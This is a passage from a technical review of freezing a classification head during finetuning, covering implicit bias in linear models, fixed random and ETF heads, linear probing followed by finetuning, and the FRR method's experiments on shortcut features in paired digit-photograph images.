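Models with one branch per input are known as diagonal linear networks. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed that when both layers train, the scale of the starting weights moves these networks between lazy and rich training. Training from large weights reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the starting weights are very small, it instead reaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to use few inputs. In the example above, that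 solution uses only the simple feature, since a weight of 0.5 on x_s has the same effect as a weight of 1 on x_c. This is why the complex feature's share falls from 7% to 0.7% as the starting weights shrink.

The effect of freezing the head also depends on the relative sizes of the layers. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, derived the penalty for layers that start at different scales. If the starting head is large compared with both the backbone weights and the solution, the penalty is approximately w_j²/(4v_j²), the same as for a frozen head up to a constant factor. So freezing a head that is already large should make little difference. If both head weights in the example start at 1 and both backbone weights at 0, the complex feature supplies 19% of the output when both layers train and 20% when the head is frozen. *Dynamical Decoupling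 of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) reports a similar result for very wide nonlinear networks. It analyzes a lazy phase of training with the output weights fixed, then lets them train and finds that they barely change.

Freezing the head gives up an advantage of training both layers. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) identifies a regime called nested feature selection, in which finetuning relies on a small subset of the pretrained features. The squared penalty of a frozen head does not push finetuning towards using few features. Freezing therefore helps if the small subset would be colour alone, but hurts if the new task needs only a few of the pretrained features and the rest are distractions.

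Anguita and colleagues prove that finetuning cannot have both the strongest preference for features that mattered in pretraining and the strongest preference for using few of them. In one limit of their model, the penalty is Σ w_j²/|p_j|, where p_j is the weight that pretraining gave to feature j. If pretraining left the two layers balanced, so that the head weights satisfy v_j² = |p_j|, freezing the head gives a penalty of the same form on changes from the pretrained solution. For a change of a given size, this penalty is smallest on the features that pretraining used most, whether those are simple or complex.

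### How a backbone can get round a frozen head

The separate branches protect the complex feature because x_s cannot enter the complex branch. Most backbones don't separate their inputs this way. Replacing the branches with a full 2 × 2 matrix, while keeping the same inputs, head weights and starting features, shows how much the separation matters, because either input can then reach either feature.

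| Starting head weights (simple, complex) | Separate branches, head frozen | Shared backbone, head frozen | Shared backbone, both layers train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| 0.05, 0.2 | 80% | 23% | 30% |
| 0.2, 0.05 | 1.7% | 19% | 15% |

With the shared backbone, the frozen head's division between the features almost disappears. Head weights of 0.05 and 0.2 gave the complex input 80% of the output with separate branches, but only 23% with the shared backbone.

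This follows from the equation for the shared backbone. The correction to w is proportional to the training input whatever the head's direction, so 80% of the output that training adds comes from x_s and 20% from x_c. Training the backbone adds this correction to both features in proportion to their head weights. The feature meant for the complex input starts as 0.2x_c and ends as 1.80x_s + 1.10x_c. On the training data, 77% of its value comes from the simple input, and the large head weight intended for the complex input amplifies the simple one.

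A frozen head preserves a division between features only if the backbone cannot encode the simple feature in the coordinates meant for the complex one, or if little of the required output is left to fit. Suppose a probed head already produces 0.9 of the required output, with 80% of that coming from the complex input. The simple input then supplies 80% of the remaining 0.1 and the complex input 20%, so the complex input's final share is still 74%.

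With the logistic loss used for classification, that protection depends on stopping finetuning early. Below a frozen head, w follows ordinary gradient flow, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies, and w slowly turns towards the maximum-margin direction for the training inputs. In this example, that direction gives the complex input a 20% share. A short finetuning run may preserve much of the original division between the inputs, but training indefinitely would not.

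Addepalli and colleagues freeze the head to prevent a related problem. Their method uses FRR, a penalty that is low when the features can be recovered from the logits. They feared that if the backbone and head were both trained with FRR, the backbone might output many copies of a single simple feature, since these are easy to recover and would keep the penalty low.

Freezing the head rules out solutions in which it adapts to the copies, but a shared backbone could still use colour alone to produce the feature values that the frozen head maps to the correct class. If those values can be recovered from the logits, the penalty would be low in that case too. The networks for paired images prevent this by using a separate backbone for each half.

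Experiments confirm that backbones can adapt to a head that stays fixed during training. *Fix your classifier* (2018) reports little or no loss of accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet when the head is not trained. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) fixed the head as a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF), in which the class vectors have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. With three classes, the vectors lie in a plane at 120° to one another. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ResNets with this head were as accurate as those with a trained one.

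Their features also collapsed in the same way, becoming nearly identical for all training images of a class. After this collapse, nearly every coordinate that varies encodes the class label, so distinguishing colour coordinates from shape coordinates is no longer very meaningful. The backbone may have derived the label from either cue. These experiments did not include a shortcut, so good accuracy under a fixed head is weak evidence about which cue a network would use.

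### More than two classes

With several classes, the head is a matrix W with one column per class. Let z be the features of an image, p the predicted probabilities, and e_y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

∇_z ℓ = W(p − e_y)

The gradient with respect to the features is a combination of differences between the head's columns, because the entries of p − e_y add up to zero. With ten classes and 512 features, these gradients lie in a subspace of at most nine dimensions. Freezing the head keeps this subspace the same throughout finetuning.

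Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, derive essentially the same formula for feature change as Tomihari and Sato, in which a kernel determines how an update on one image changes the features of another. If the backbone is linear, this kernel is the dot product of the two inputs times the identity matrix. The features then change only within the span of the head's columns, and any part outside it keeps its pretrained value. A complex feature stored there would be preserved, but the frozen head could not use it. In a nonlinear backbone, the kernel can mix coordinates, so features outside the span can also change.

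Ren and colleagues also found that when full finetuning starts from an untrained head, the head's direction changes a lot in the first steps, which can push the features in inconsistent directions. When the head was first probed for 1,024 epochs, its direction hardly changed during finetuning. Freezing a linear head removes this inconsistency, but the features can still change a lot if the frozen head is poor, because it leaves large prediction errors for the backbone to correct.

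The angles between the columns affect how fast the backbone learns to separate the classes. When the head's learning rate is zero, the equation that Kunin and colleagues give for several outputs becomes, for the squared loss used above,

d(BᵀW)/dt = −2Xᵀ(XBᵀW − Y)WᵀW

The matrix WᵀW contains the dot products between the class vectors. If two classes have unit-length vectors with a cosine of 0.9 between them, the backbone learns the sum of their scores at a relative speed of 1.9 and the difference at 0.1. It therefore learns the difference, which distinguishes the two classes, 19 times more slowly than the sum. With an ETF head, it learns all such differences at the same speed.

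A fixed ETF can help when some classes have few examples. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) attributes the problem with rare classes to unbalanced gradients on a trainable head. These gradients pull each class vector towards the features of its own class and push it away from those of other classes, and the pull is weak for a class with few examples. Fixing the head stops the gradients from moving the vectors. But a rare class is a different problem from a rare combination, such as a water bird on land. Fixing the vectors for the two kinds of bird would not stop the backbone from using the background to tell them apart.

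### Nonlinear backbones

Freezing the head always makes a linear network lazy, but not necessarily a nonlinear one. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron is active only for inputs on one side of a boundary. Training the backbone can move that boundary, which changes the kernel even when the output weights stay fixed.

Kunin and colleagues analysed this for networks whose first layer learns much faster than the second, which is close to freezing the head. When the network's overall scale was small, the neurons turned quickly towards directions set by the data while the output was still near zero. In an experiment where a small network generated the labels, the hidden neurons of a larger network aligned closely with those of the small one. They did not align this way when the starting weights made the second layer learn faster. So a network can learn features quickly with a fixed head, although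 this experiment had no competing shortcut.

A theorem by Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, does include one. Their network has one hidden layer, and every output weight is permanently 1. Each input consists of separate patches, one containing a core feature of strength β_c that always matches the label, and another a spurious feature of strength β_s that usually does. The hidden neurons cube their inputs. If s is a neuron's alignment with the spurious feature and c its alignment with the core one, the alignments grow early in training at rates roughly proportional to

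β_s³s² and β_c³c²

The more strongly a neuron responds to a feature, the faster that response grows. In the separate linear branches, this feedback loop needed a trainable head, but here the cubic activation produces it within the backbone.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core one, always matches the label, and starts with the same alignment. Its growth coefficient is then eight times as large. By the time s reaches infinity in these equations, c has grown by only a seventh. In a real network, s would stop growing once the model fitted the labels, leaving little error to drive further learning of the core feature.

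Deng and colleagues prove that after a set number of steps, their network has learned the spurious feature while its alignment with the core feature remains close to the random starting value. Test accuracy then equals the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and worst-group accuracy is zero. The spurious feature wins if

β_c³ < β_s³(2α − 1)

where α is the share of training examples in which it matches. For α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, it has to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature. When the two groups are equally large, the first gradient on the spurious feature is zero. The method they propose therefore begins training on a small balanced subset and adds the remaining data gradually.

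Freezing the output layer did not protect the core feature here, but that layer was uninformative because it weighted every neuron equally and the neurons had no assigned features. The theorem does not cover a trained head on a pretrained backbone, which already has some division between features when finetuning starts.

Whichever layers train, the features also compete to reduce the same prediction error. Qiu and colleagues calculated that once part of a network predicts the label as well as the shortcut allows, the gradient for the reliable feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) times its value without the shortcut, where λ is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. That is 19% at λ = 0.95, 4% at 0.99, and zero at 1. Freezing the head does not restore this gradient. It can only help the complex feature contribute before the simple one has removed most of the error.

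A frozen head can also make it hard to learn features that pretraining missed. When the head trains very fast, as in the setting Boursier and Flammarion study, a small, unused neuron can acquire a large output weight, which makes it turn towards the new feature much faster than the established neurons move. With the head frozen, each ReLU neuron's contribution changes at a speed proportional to the square of its fixed output weight, so a neuron with an output weight near zero learns very slowly. The weight's sign is also fixed, and a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so a neuron with a negative output weight can only lower the score, even if the new feature should raise it.

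## How the choice of frozen head affects the features

The choice of frozen head determines how far the features have to move during finetuning. In the linear model with a shared backbone, the distance has a simple formula. If training ends with a perfect fit, the features of a training input x move by

‖(B − B₀)x‖ = |y − f₀(x)| / ‖v‖

where f₀(x) is the model's output before finetuning. The numerator is the error that the head leaves at the start, and the denominator is the head's size.

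Suppose the head and the features both have length one and the label is 1. In 512 dimensions, a random head is almost perpendicular to any given feature vector, with a typical cosine of 0.04. The output therefore starts near zero, and the features have to move by about 0.96, nearly their own length, to fit the label. If a head of the same length trained by linear probing starts with an output of 0.9, the features have to move by only 0.1.

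### Random heads

A random head assigns each class a direction unrelated to what the pretrained features encode, so the backbone has to learn to map images of each class to that class's direction.

Networks trained from scratch work well with a frozen random head. *Fix your classifier* used random heads whose columns were perpendicular and of length one, and rescaled every feature vector to length one. This keeps the logits between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for confident predictions. With ten classes and no biases, no class could receive a probability above about 24%. The method therefore multiplies all the logits by one trained number and trains a bias for each class, so only the directions of the head's columns stay fixed. The trained number grew logarithmically during training, much as the length of an ordinary head does.

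| Network and dataset | Trained head | Fixed random head |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

The largest loss was half a point, for a network with more than half of its weights in the head. On CIFAR-10, the trained head reached a much lower training error but did no better on validation images.

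Random directions worked poorly for a language model with a vocabulary of about 33,000 words. Fixed word vectors that already encoded similarities between words did better, reaching a perplexity of 81.2, but trained weights reached 74.1 (lower is better). The paper suggests that perpendicular class vectors are a poor fit for closely related classes. The same problem could arise in finetuning, because pretrained features often place similar classes close together and a random head does not reflect this arrangement.

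The paper includes no OOD test, but some indirect evidence suggests that rescaling the features could affect shortcut use. *SpurAudio* (2026) studied audio classifiers that learn each class from a few examples. Heads that compared only the directions of feature vectors were less affected by misleading background sounds than heads that also responded to their lengths. Putting a direction-only head on a backbone trained with a length-sensitive head gave the largest robustness gain in that study's head-swapping tests. The proposed explanation is that the networks encode the foreground in the direction of the features and the background in their length. Rescaling would not remove a shortcut that changes the direction of the features, as colour might in an image classifier.

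### Heads with equal angles

A simplex ETF replaces random directions with evenly spaced ones. For three classes, the vectors could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair. For K classes, the cosine is −1/(K − 1). No arrangement can make all the angles wider. If K unit vectors have a common cosine c, their sum has squared length K + K(K − 1)c, which cannot be negative, so c cannot be below −1/(K − 1).

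The angle between an ETF's columns is 96° for ten classes and barely more than 90° for a thousand, so an ETF gets closer to a set of perpendicular vectors as the number of classes grows. With the usual loss, the two kinds of head are equivalent apart from scale. Subtracting the average column from every column of a perpendicular head produces an ETF and shifts all of an image's logits by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The results of *Fix your classifier* are therefore also evidence about ETF heads.

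People choose this shape because trained networks tend to reach it anyway. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes how the class averages of the features and the columns of the head both approach an ETF late in training. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* proposes fixing the head and reducing the number of features to the number of classes, since the shape needs only K − 1 dimensions. *Regular Polytope Networks* (2021) uses the corners of other regular shapes. A four-dimensional cube has 16 corners, so ten classes would leave six for classes added later.

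An ETF can have any orientation, which matters when the backbone is pretrained. For example, the features of three classes may already lie 120° apart. If the head uses the same three directions but assigns each one to the wrong class, the backbone has to rotate every class's features by 120°, even though they were already well separated. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) avoids this by finding the ETF nearest to the current features at each training step. That head keeps its shape but can rotate, so it isn't frozen. One could instead find the nearest ETF once, before finetuning, and freeze it.

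*Deep Neural Network Models Trained With A Fixed Random Classifier Transfer Better* (2024) tests whether a fixed ETF head produces features that transfer well. Tiomoko Ali, Michieli and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the head fixed, then finetuned the model on other datasets.

| Target dataset | Pretrained with a trained head | Pretrained with a fixed ETF head |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 38.1% | 60.3% |
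| Textures (DTD) | 29.1% | 40.9% |
| Pets | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| STL-10 | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.1% | 94.4% |

The gains on the first three datasets are large, but the baselines are weak. Ren and colleagues reached 97.5% on STL-10 and 91.3% on Flowers by finetuning an ImageNet-pretrained network with an ordinary trained head. Better finetuning might therefore remove much of the advantage. Tiomoko Ali and colleagues call some of these datasets "out-of-domain", but they finetuned on each one before testing, so the results do not measure OOD accuracy as defined here.

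An ETF shape does not show which cue the features encode. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the type of image corruption usually matched the class. In the first 60 epochs, the networks learned the corruption, and their features moved quickly towards an ETF. The networks later fitted the mismatched training images too, but their accuracy on new mismatched images stayed low.

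Their remedy puts the fixed ETF in the features instead of the head. During training, each image's features include an extra fixed vector that identifies its corruption type. The head can get the shortcut from this vector, so training pushes the backbone less to learn it. At test time, they replace the vector with zeros. The method performed well on five biased datasets, but it requires a shortcut label for every training image.

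### Probed heads and the error they leave

A probed head already uses the pretrained features, so the backbone only has to correct the errors that remain. Ren and colleagues call the size of these errors the average initial energy:

E = average of ‖e_y − p₀‖ over the training examples

Here p₀ is the list of predicted probabilities when finetuning begins, and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With ten classes, the energy is 0.95 if the head gives every class the same probability, 0.11 if it gives the correct class 90% and divides the rest evenly, and 0.01 if it does the same with 99%. Energy depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so a head that classifies every training image correctly can still leave some energy.

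They show that the average distance the features move is at most c · E, where c is the product of the learning rate, the number of steps, a bound on the head's size and a bound on the kernel. The proof assumes that the kernel barely changes and that the errors shrink during finetuning. Measurements on a small network supported the first assumption for a pretrained backbone, but not for a random one.

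This bound grows with the size of the head, whereas the formula at the start of this section has the size in the denominator. The bound is loose because it holds the error at its starting level for all the steps. A larger head gives each step a bigger effect, but it also removes the error sooner.

Ren and colleagues varied the length of the probe from 0 to 200 epochs before finetuning the whole network. The "best length" in the table is the one with the highest validation accuracy.

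| Target and pretraining | Training accuracy of the probe | Finetuned without probing | After 200 epochs of probing | After the best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ImageNet with MoCo | 59.7% | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Flowers, ImageNet labels | 85.8% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| Flowers, CIFAR-10 labels | 7.0% | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% |
| STL-10, ImageNet with MoCo | 91.9% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
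| STL-10, ImageNet labels | 96.3% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| STL-10, CIFAR-10 labels | 75.2% | 86.8% | 84.8% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet with MoCo | 56.4% | 80.4% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet labels | 62.7% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 labels | 11.7% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 66.0% |

The best length beat both extremes every time, by 0.1 to 3 points. The search covered both extremes and several other lengths, any of which could have scored slightly higher by chance, so the smallest gains may be noise.

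Energy does not explain the result in the third row. The long probe classified only 7% of its training images correctly, so it left the backbone plenty of error to reduce. Yet finetuning from it was 17 points worse than finetuning from an untrained head. Perhaps a head fitted to features that barely separate the flowers pushes the backbone in unhelpful directions, and freezing such a head would probably make the result worse.

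Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the remaining error matters. Label smoothing replaces a fully certain label with one that gives a small probability to every class. A probe trained on smoothed labels stays less confident, so it leaves some error even after it converges. In the next table, "turn" is one minus the cosine between an image's features before and after finetuning. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, one with labels and one with SimCLR, and finetuned on STL-10.

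| Labels for probing, then finetuning | SimCLR: turn | SimCLR: accuracy | With labels: turn | With labels: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 0.004 | 93.9% | 0.017 | 97.6% |
| Smoothed, ordinary | 0.014 | 94.3% | 0.055 | 97.9% |
| Smoothed, smoothed | 0.005 | 94.0% | 0.026 | 97.7% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 0.011 | 93.2% | 0.085 | 97.0% |

Smoothing the labels only when training the probe made the features turn about three times as far and slightly improved accuracy, although the probe's training accuracy did not change. Smoothing them only during finetuning also made the features turn further, but accuracy fell. The error signal then lowers the model's confidence, which pushes the features in the opposite direction. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on which way the features move as well as how far.

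Probing length also affected how well a backbone worked with other heads. Ren and colleagues finetuned a small digit classifier after probing for seven lengths of time, then tried all 49 combinations of backbone and head. Backbones finetuned after little or no probing did badly with heads from other runs, but after longer probing the backbones and heads were nearly interchangeable.

### What carries over to a frozen head

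Ren and colleagues also train the head in the second stage, so their accuracy figures do not show what happens when it is frozen. The link between remaining error and feature movement still holds with a frozen head, and is simpler because the head's size and direction stay constant. They also found that, for a head of a given size, the new features overlap most with the old ones when the probe's outputs are half of their targets, and this holds exactly in the linear model.

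The advantage of stopping the probe early may not hold when the head is frozen. In the two-dimensional example with perfect features, a half-trained head has a weight of 0.707. Full finetuning from this head ends with weights (1, 0.71), because the head keeps growing. With the head frozen, the model ends at (1, 0.5), which is further from the correct (1, 1).

Stopping the probe early may also increase reliance on a simple feature. In the shared-backbone example from the previous section, the probe produced 0.9 of the required output, mostly from the complex input, which kept a 74% share after finetuning. If probing stops at half of the required output, finetuning supplies the rest mainly from the simple input, and the complex input's final share falls to 50%. Ren and colleagues did not test OOD data or shortcuts, so it is unclear how often this happens in real networks.

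### The size of the head

Tomihari and Sato split the kernel for the logits into one part that comes from training the head and another that comes from training the backbone:

(g(x)ᵀg(xᵢ) + 1) · I + WᵀK(x, xᵢ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, W is the starting head, and K is the kernel for the features. Freezing the head and its biases removes the first part. The second part grows with the square of the head's size.

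On four language datasets, the backbone part accounted for about 20% of the initial change in the logits when finetuning started from an untrained head, and more than 99% when it started from a probed head. Freezing a probed head should therefore make little difference at the beginning of finetuning, at least for models like these. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, the head's length was 120 both after probing and after LP-FT, which supports this, although the head's direction could still have changed. Tomihari and Sato did not test a frozen head.

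Heads grow more in probing than in full finetuning because the head has to do all of the fitting. It also usually cannot separate the classes perfectly, so minimizing the loss keeps increasing its weights. In the rescaling experiments described earlier, larger starting heads generally reduced feature movement. With large heads, features also generally moved less under LP-FT than under full finetuning, except on a dataset with only 225 training examples.

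Smaller feature changes did not clearly improve OOD accuracy. The models in the next table learned to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The other three datasets also test sentiment but contain different kinds of text.

| Procedure | Amazon (ID) | Dynasent (OOD) | SemEval (OOD) | SST-5 (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| Full finetuning | 88.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 72.5% |
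| LP-FT | 88.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 73.8% |

Features moved only a seventh to a tenth as far under LP-FT as under full finetuning, but OOD accuracy differed by no more than 1.3 points, which is close to the variation between runs. LP-FT also used a learning rate one tenth as large, so the size of the head cannot be the only reason for the smaller movement. On SST-5, the second stage of LP-FT improved on linear probing by 17 points while moving the features only a tenth as far as full finetuning did.

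The size of the head also affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The overconfidence described earlier appeared mainly in the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, since the average gap was almost the same for LP-FT (21.7 percentage points) and full finetuning (21.2). Rescaling the logits, which is equivalent to shrinking the head and its biases after training, reduced these averages to 5.5 and 5.1. Shrinking a frozen head before finetuning would instead make the features move further.

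The kernel analysis applies only while the network behaves almost linearly. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) found in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that networks often behave this way when finetuning presents the task as filling in a missing word. Tomihari and Sato used ordinary classification heads, so that finding offers less support for applying the analysis to their experiments.

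### Too little change and too much

A fully probed head can leave too little error for the backbone to learn anything new, while a random head can force it to rearrange features that were already useful. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this trade-off using clusters of features. If the features change very little, the clusters of different classes still overlap. A moderate change stretches the features roughly along their original directions and separates the clusters. A large change can also separate them, but it may distort the pretrained features.

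Linear probing can perform poorly because it leaves the pretrained features unchanged. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports that it had the lowest validation AUC of all the strategies tried, at 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment with one missing feature, every other method eventually reached almost zero training loss. Linear probing could not, because no weighting of the pretrained features could replace the missing one.

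The opposite failure appears in EEGPT, one of the brain-recording models described earlier. On a second dataset, its accuracy fell from 35.2% with a frozen backbone to 19.5% after full finetuning. CBraMod usually improved with full finetuning, and *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* links this difference to how each model was pretrained. CBraMod learned by filling in hidden patches of the signal, and its features seem to tolerate finetuning better.

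No formula gives in advance how much the features should change. Ren and colleagues recommend trying several probing lengths and choosing by validation accuracy, which is reasonable when the test data resemble the validation data. This method can choose the wrong model if the training and validation data contain the same shortcut. In the experiment by Trivedi and colleagues with 99% matching pairs, choosing by ID accuracy would have selected full finetuning over LP-FT, although full finetuning relied far more on the digit.

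## Training a diverse head and freezing it: the direct comparison

Addepalli and colleagues change how the head trains rather than choosing among ordinary heads by validation accuracy. They add a penalty that makes the head's scores preserve information about complex features as well as simple ones. They then finetune from that head, both with all layers training and with the head frozen. No other published experiment on shortcuts seems to compare the two choices so directly.

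### Three training steps

The method begins with ordinary training and then changes one part of the network at a time:

1. The backbone and head train together on the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. With the backbone frozen, a new head trains on cross-entropy plus the Feature Reconstruction Regularizer (FRR). Addepalli and colleagues call this step FRR-L.
3. With the new head frozen, the backbone trains on the same combination of losses. This step is FRR-FLFT.

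The penalty for an input x is

L_FRR = ‖g(x) − T(Wᵀg(x))‖

Here Wᵀg(x) is the vector of logits, and the decoder T estimates the features from the logits. The penalty is small when the features can be recovered from the logits alone. In the simplest version, T multiplies the logits by an m × k weight matrix φ. The full loss is cross-entropy plus λ · L_FRR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and can differ between the two steps. The head and the decoder train together in step 2, and both stay fixed in step 3.

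With ten classes, a linear decoder can reconstruct features that vary in at most ten dimensions, while the backbone may output 512 features or more. The head usually cannot preserve everything, so the penalty affects what it keeps. If the logits reflect only the digit in a paired image, the decoder can recover the digit's features but not the differences between photographs of the same class.

The decoder has to be fairly weak for this to work. On three natural-image datasets, FRR-L averaged about 69% OOD accuracy with a linear decoder and 67.6% with a two-layer decoder. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that a stronger decoder can rebuild complex features from only a little information in the logits. Making the decoder share the head's weights also gave 67.6%, perhaps because this constrains the head too tightly.

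### Why the penalty offsets replication

In the toy problem, x₁ has d copies, and the maximum-margin head gives them d times the total weight of x₂. Addepalli and colleagues prove that a head minimising FRR gives the two features equal total weight. Their result requires that the head classify every example correctly and that the penalty is measured by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest error in any coordinate.

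A short argument shows why. Let s be the logit, and let the decoder estimate x₁ as c₁s and x₂ as c₂s, with both constants positive. Raising s lowers x₁ − c₁s and x₂ − c₂s together, so the larger of the two errors is smallest when they are equal in size and opposite in sign:

x₁ − c₁s = −(x₂ − c₂s), which gives s = (x₁ + x₂)/(c₁ + c₂)

The best logit is therefore proportional to x₁ + x₂. Extra copies of x₁ make no difference, because they all have the same error and only the largest error counts. (The proof in the preprint leaves out the correlation between x₁ and x₂, but the result still holds when it is included.)

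The next table compares the two heads for d = 5, using a decoder that multiplies the logit by one half. The errors are averages over the training distribution.

| Head | Logit | Error in each copy of x₁ | Error in x₂ | Largest error | Sum of all six errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | (5x₁ + x₂)/3 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| FRR | x₁ + x₂ | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The choice of norm matters here because the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the errors, would count each of the five copies separately and give the maximum-margin head the lower penalty. Addepalli and colleagues allow either norm in general but used ℓ∞ for their experiment with digits and photographs.

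In the earlier test where x₁ stops predicting the label, the five-copy head misclassifies 30% of positive examples, while the FRR head makes no errors. However, the FRR head weights x₁ and x₂ equally, so if x₁ points to the wrong class as strongly as x₂ points to the right one, its score is zero and the classes tie.

The proof considers the penalty alone, whereas in practice λ has to balance it against cross-entropy. When Addepalli and colleagues simulated the toy problem, they chose hyperparameters like λ using validation data that resembled the shifted test data. Such data is not normally available.

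Netrapalli, who co-developed the method, lists two further conditions in the talk *Towards neural networks robust to distributions shifts*. The backbone must already provide fairly diverse features, and the simple and complex features must vary somewhat independently within each class. The toy problem shows why the second condition matters. Without the noise, x₁ and x₂ would both equal the label, and a decoder could recover both from any head that classified correctly. The penalty would then be zero even for a head that ignored x₂.

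This could limit the method after long training, when each class's features would have collapsed, as described earlier, leaving little variation for FRR to preserve.

Before testing the frozen head, Addepalli and colleagues tried the FRR penalty on Coloured MNIST, where colour features outnumber shape features by 26 to 4. Retraining the head with FRR raised OOD accuracy from 59.1% to 64.9% and lowered ID accuracy from 99.9% to 99.6%. The output's average correlation with the colour features fell from 0.81 to 0.71, while its average correlation with the shape features rose from 0.61 to 0.65. The output therefore still correlated more with colour than with shape, but by a smaller margin.

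### The experiment with digits and photographs

The main comparison uses MNIST-CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of the paired images that Shah and colleagues introduced, with a separate ResNet-18 for each half of a pair. "Photograph-only accuracy" below means accuracy when the digit's features are averaged.

Addepalli and colleagues trained the base network for 500 epochs and ran each later step for 20, without data augmentation. They averaged all results over five runs.

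The next table shows how far a new head alone could close the gap between the base network's 51.9% and the 88.5% reached by a network trained from scratch on pairs with random digits.

| Head trained on the base network's features | Photograph-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, matching pairs | 52.7% |
| Penalty for a non-orthonormal head, matching pairs | 52.9% |
| FRR, matching pairs | 59.1% |
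| Ordinary loss, pairs with random digits | 65.1% |

FRR gained 7.2 points over the base network without using any mismatched pairs. This was slightly more than half the gain from training a head on random digits. The second row tests a simpler idea, pushing the head's class vectors to be perpendicular and of length one. It did not help, perhaps because separating the class vectors does not determine which features they use.

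### Training all layers or freezing the head

Addepalli and colleagues then finetuned from the ordinary retrained head and from the FRR head, with and without the penalty. The table gives photograph-only accuracy and its standard deviation over the five runs.

| Starting head | Loss during finetuning | All layers train | Head frozen | Gain from freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 53.3% ± 0.3 | 53.7% ± 0.4 | 0.3 |
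| Ordinary | Cross-entropy and FRR | 54.1% ± 0.4 | 60.0% ± 0.7 | 5.9 |
| FRR | Cross-entropy | 61.8% ± 0.3 | 63.7% ± 0.6 | 2.0 |
| FRR | Cross-entropy and FRR | 62.1% ± 0.4 | 68.1% ± 1.0 | 6.0 |

Freezing an ordinary head made almost no difference when the loss was also ordinary. The gain was 0.3 points, about as much as results vary between runs, and both versions finished within a point of the head they started from.

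The choice of starting head had the largest effect. The FRR head finished 8 to 10 points ahead of the ordinary one, regardless of which layers were trained or which loss was used. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 61.8% under full finetuning with ordinary cross-entropy, even though this could have returned the head to its old bias. Finetuning lasted only 20 epochs, so a longer run might give a different result.

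Using FRR during finetuning added 6.3 points with a frozen ordinary head and 4.4 with a frozen FRR head, but less than one point with either head when all layers were trained.

All eight models had ID accuracy between 99.8% and 99.9%, so this measure could not show which one used the photographs best.

The standard deviations may understate the uncertainty, because the later runs seem to share one base network. Photograph-only accuracy varied by 1.5 points between runs of the base training, but by only 0.08 points between ordinary heads retrained afterwards. Heads fitted to five different base networks would probably have varied more. If the later runs do share a base network, the two-point gain from freezing the FRR head is well above the noise for that network, but it could be larger or smaller for another.

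### Why freezing alone does little

The ordinary head already classified 99.86% of the ID test images correctly, and the training loss was presumably close to zero. This left little error for either kind of finetuning to use in improving the photographs' features.

The FRR head may have left more for finetuning to learn. The penalty competes with cross-entropy during head training, so the head could be less confident even when its predictions are correct. The head also relies more on the photograph, so more of the remaining gradient goes to that branch. Either effect could explain why ordinary finetuning with the FRR head frozen gained 4.6 points, but accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

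The FRR penalty gives the backbone something to learn even when the classification loss is near zero. Suppose that each branch outputs a single feature, g_s for the digit and g_c for the photograph, and that both should be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. With equal head weights of 1 and a decoder that halves the logit, the penalty is

max(|g_s − (g_s + g_c)/2|, |g_c − (g_s + g_c)/2|) = |g_s − g_c|/2

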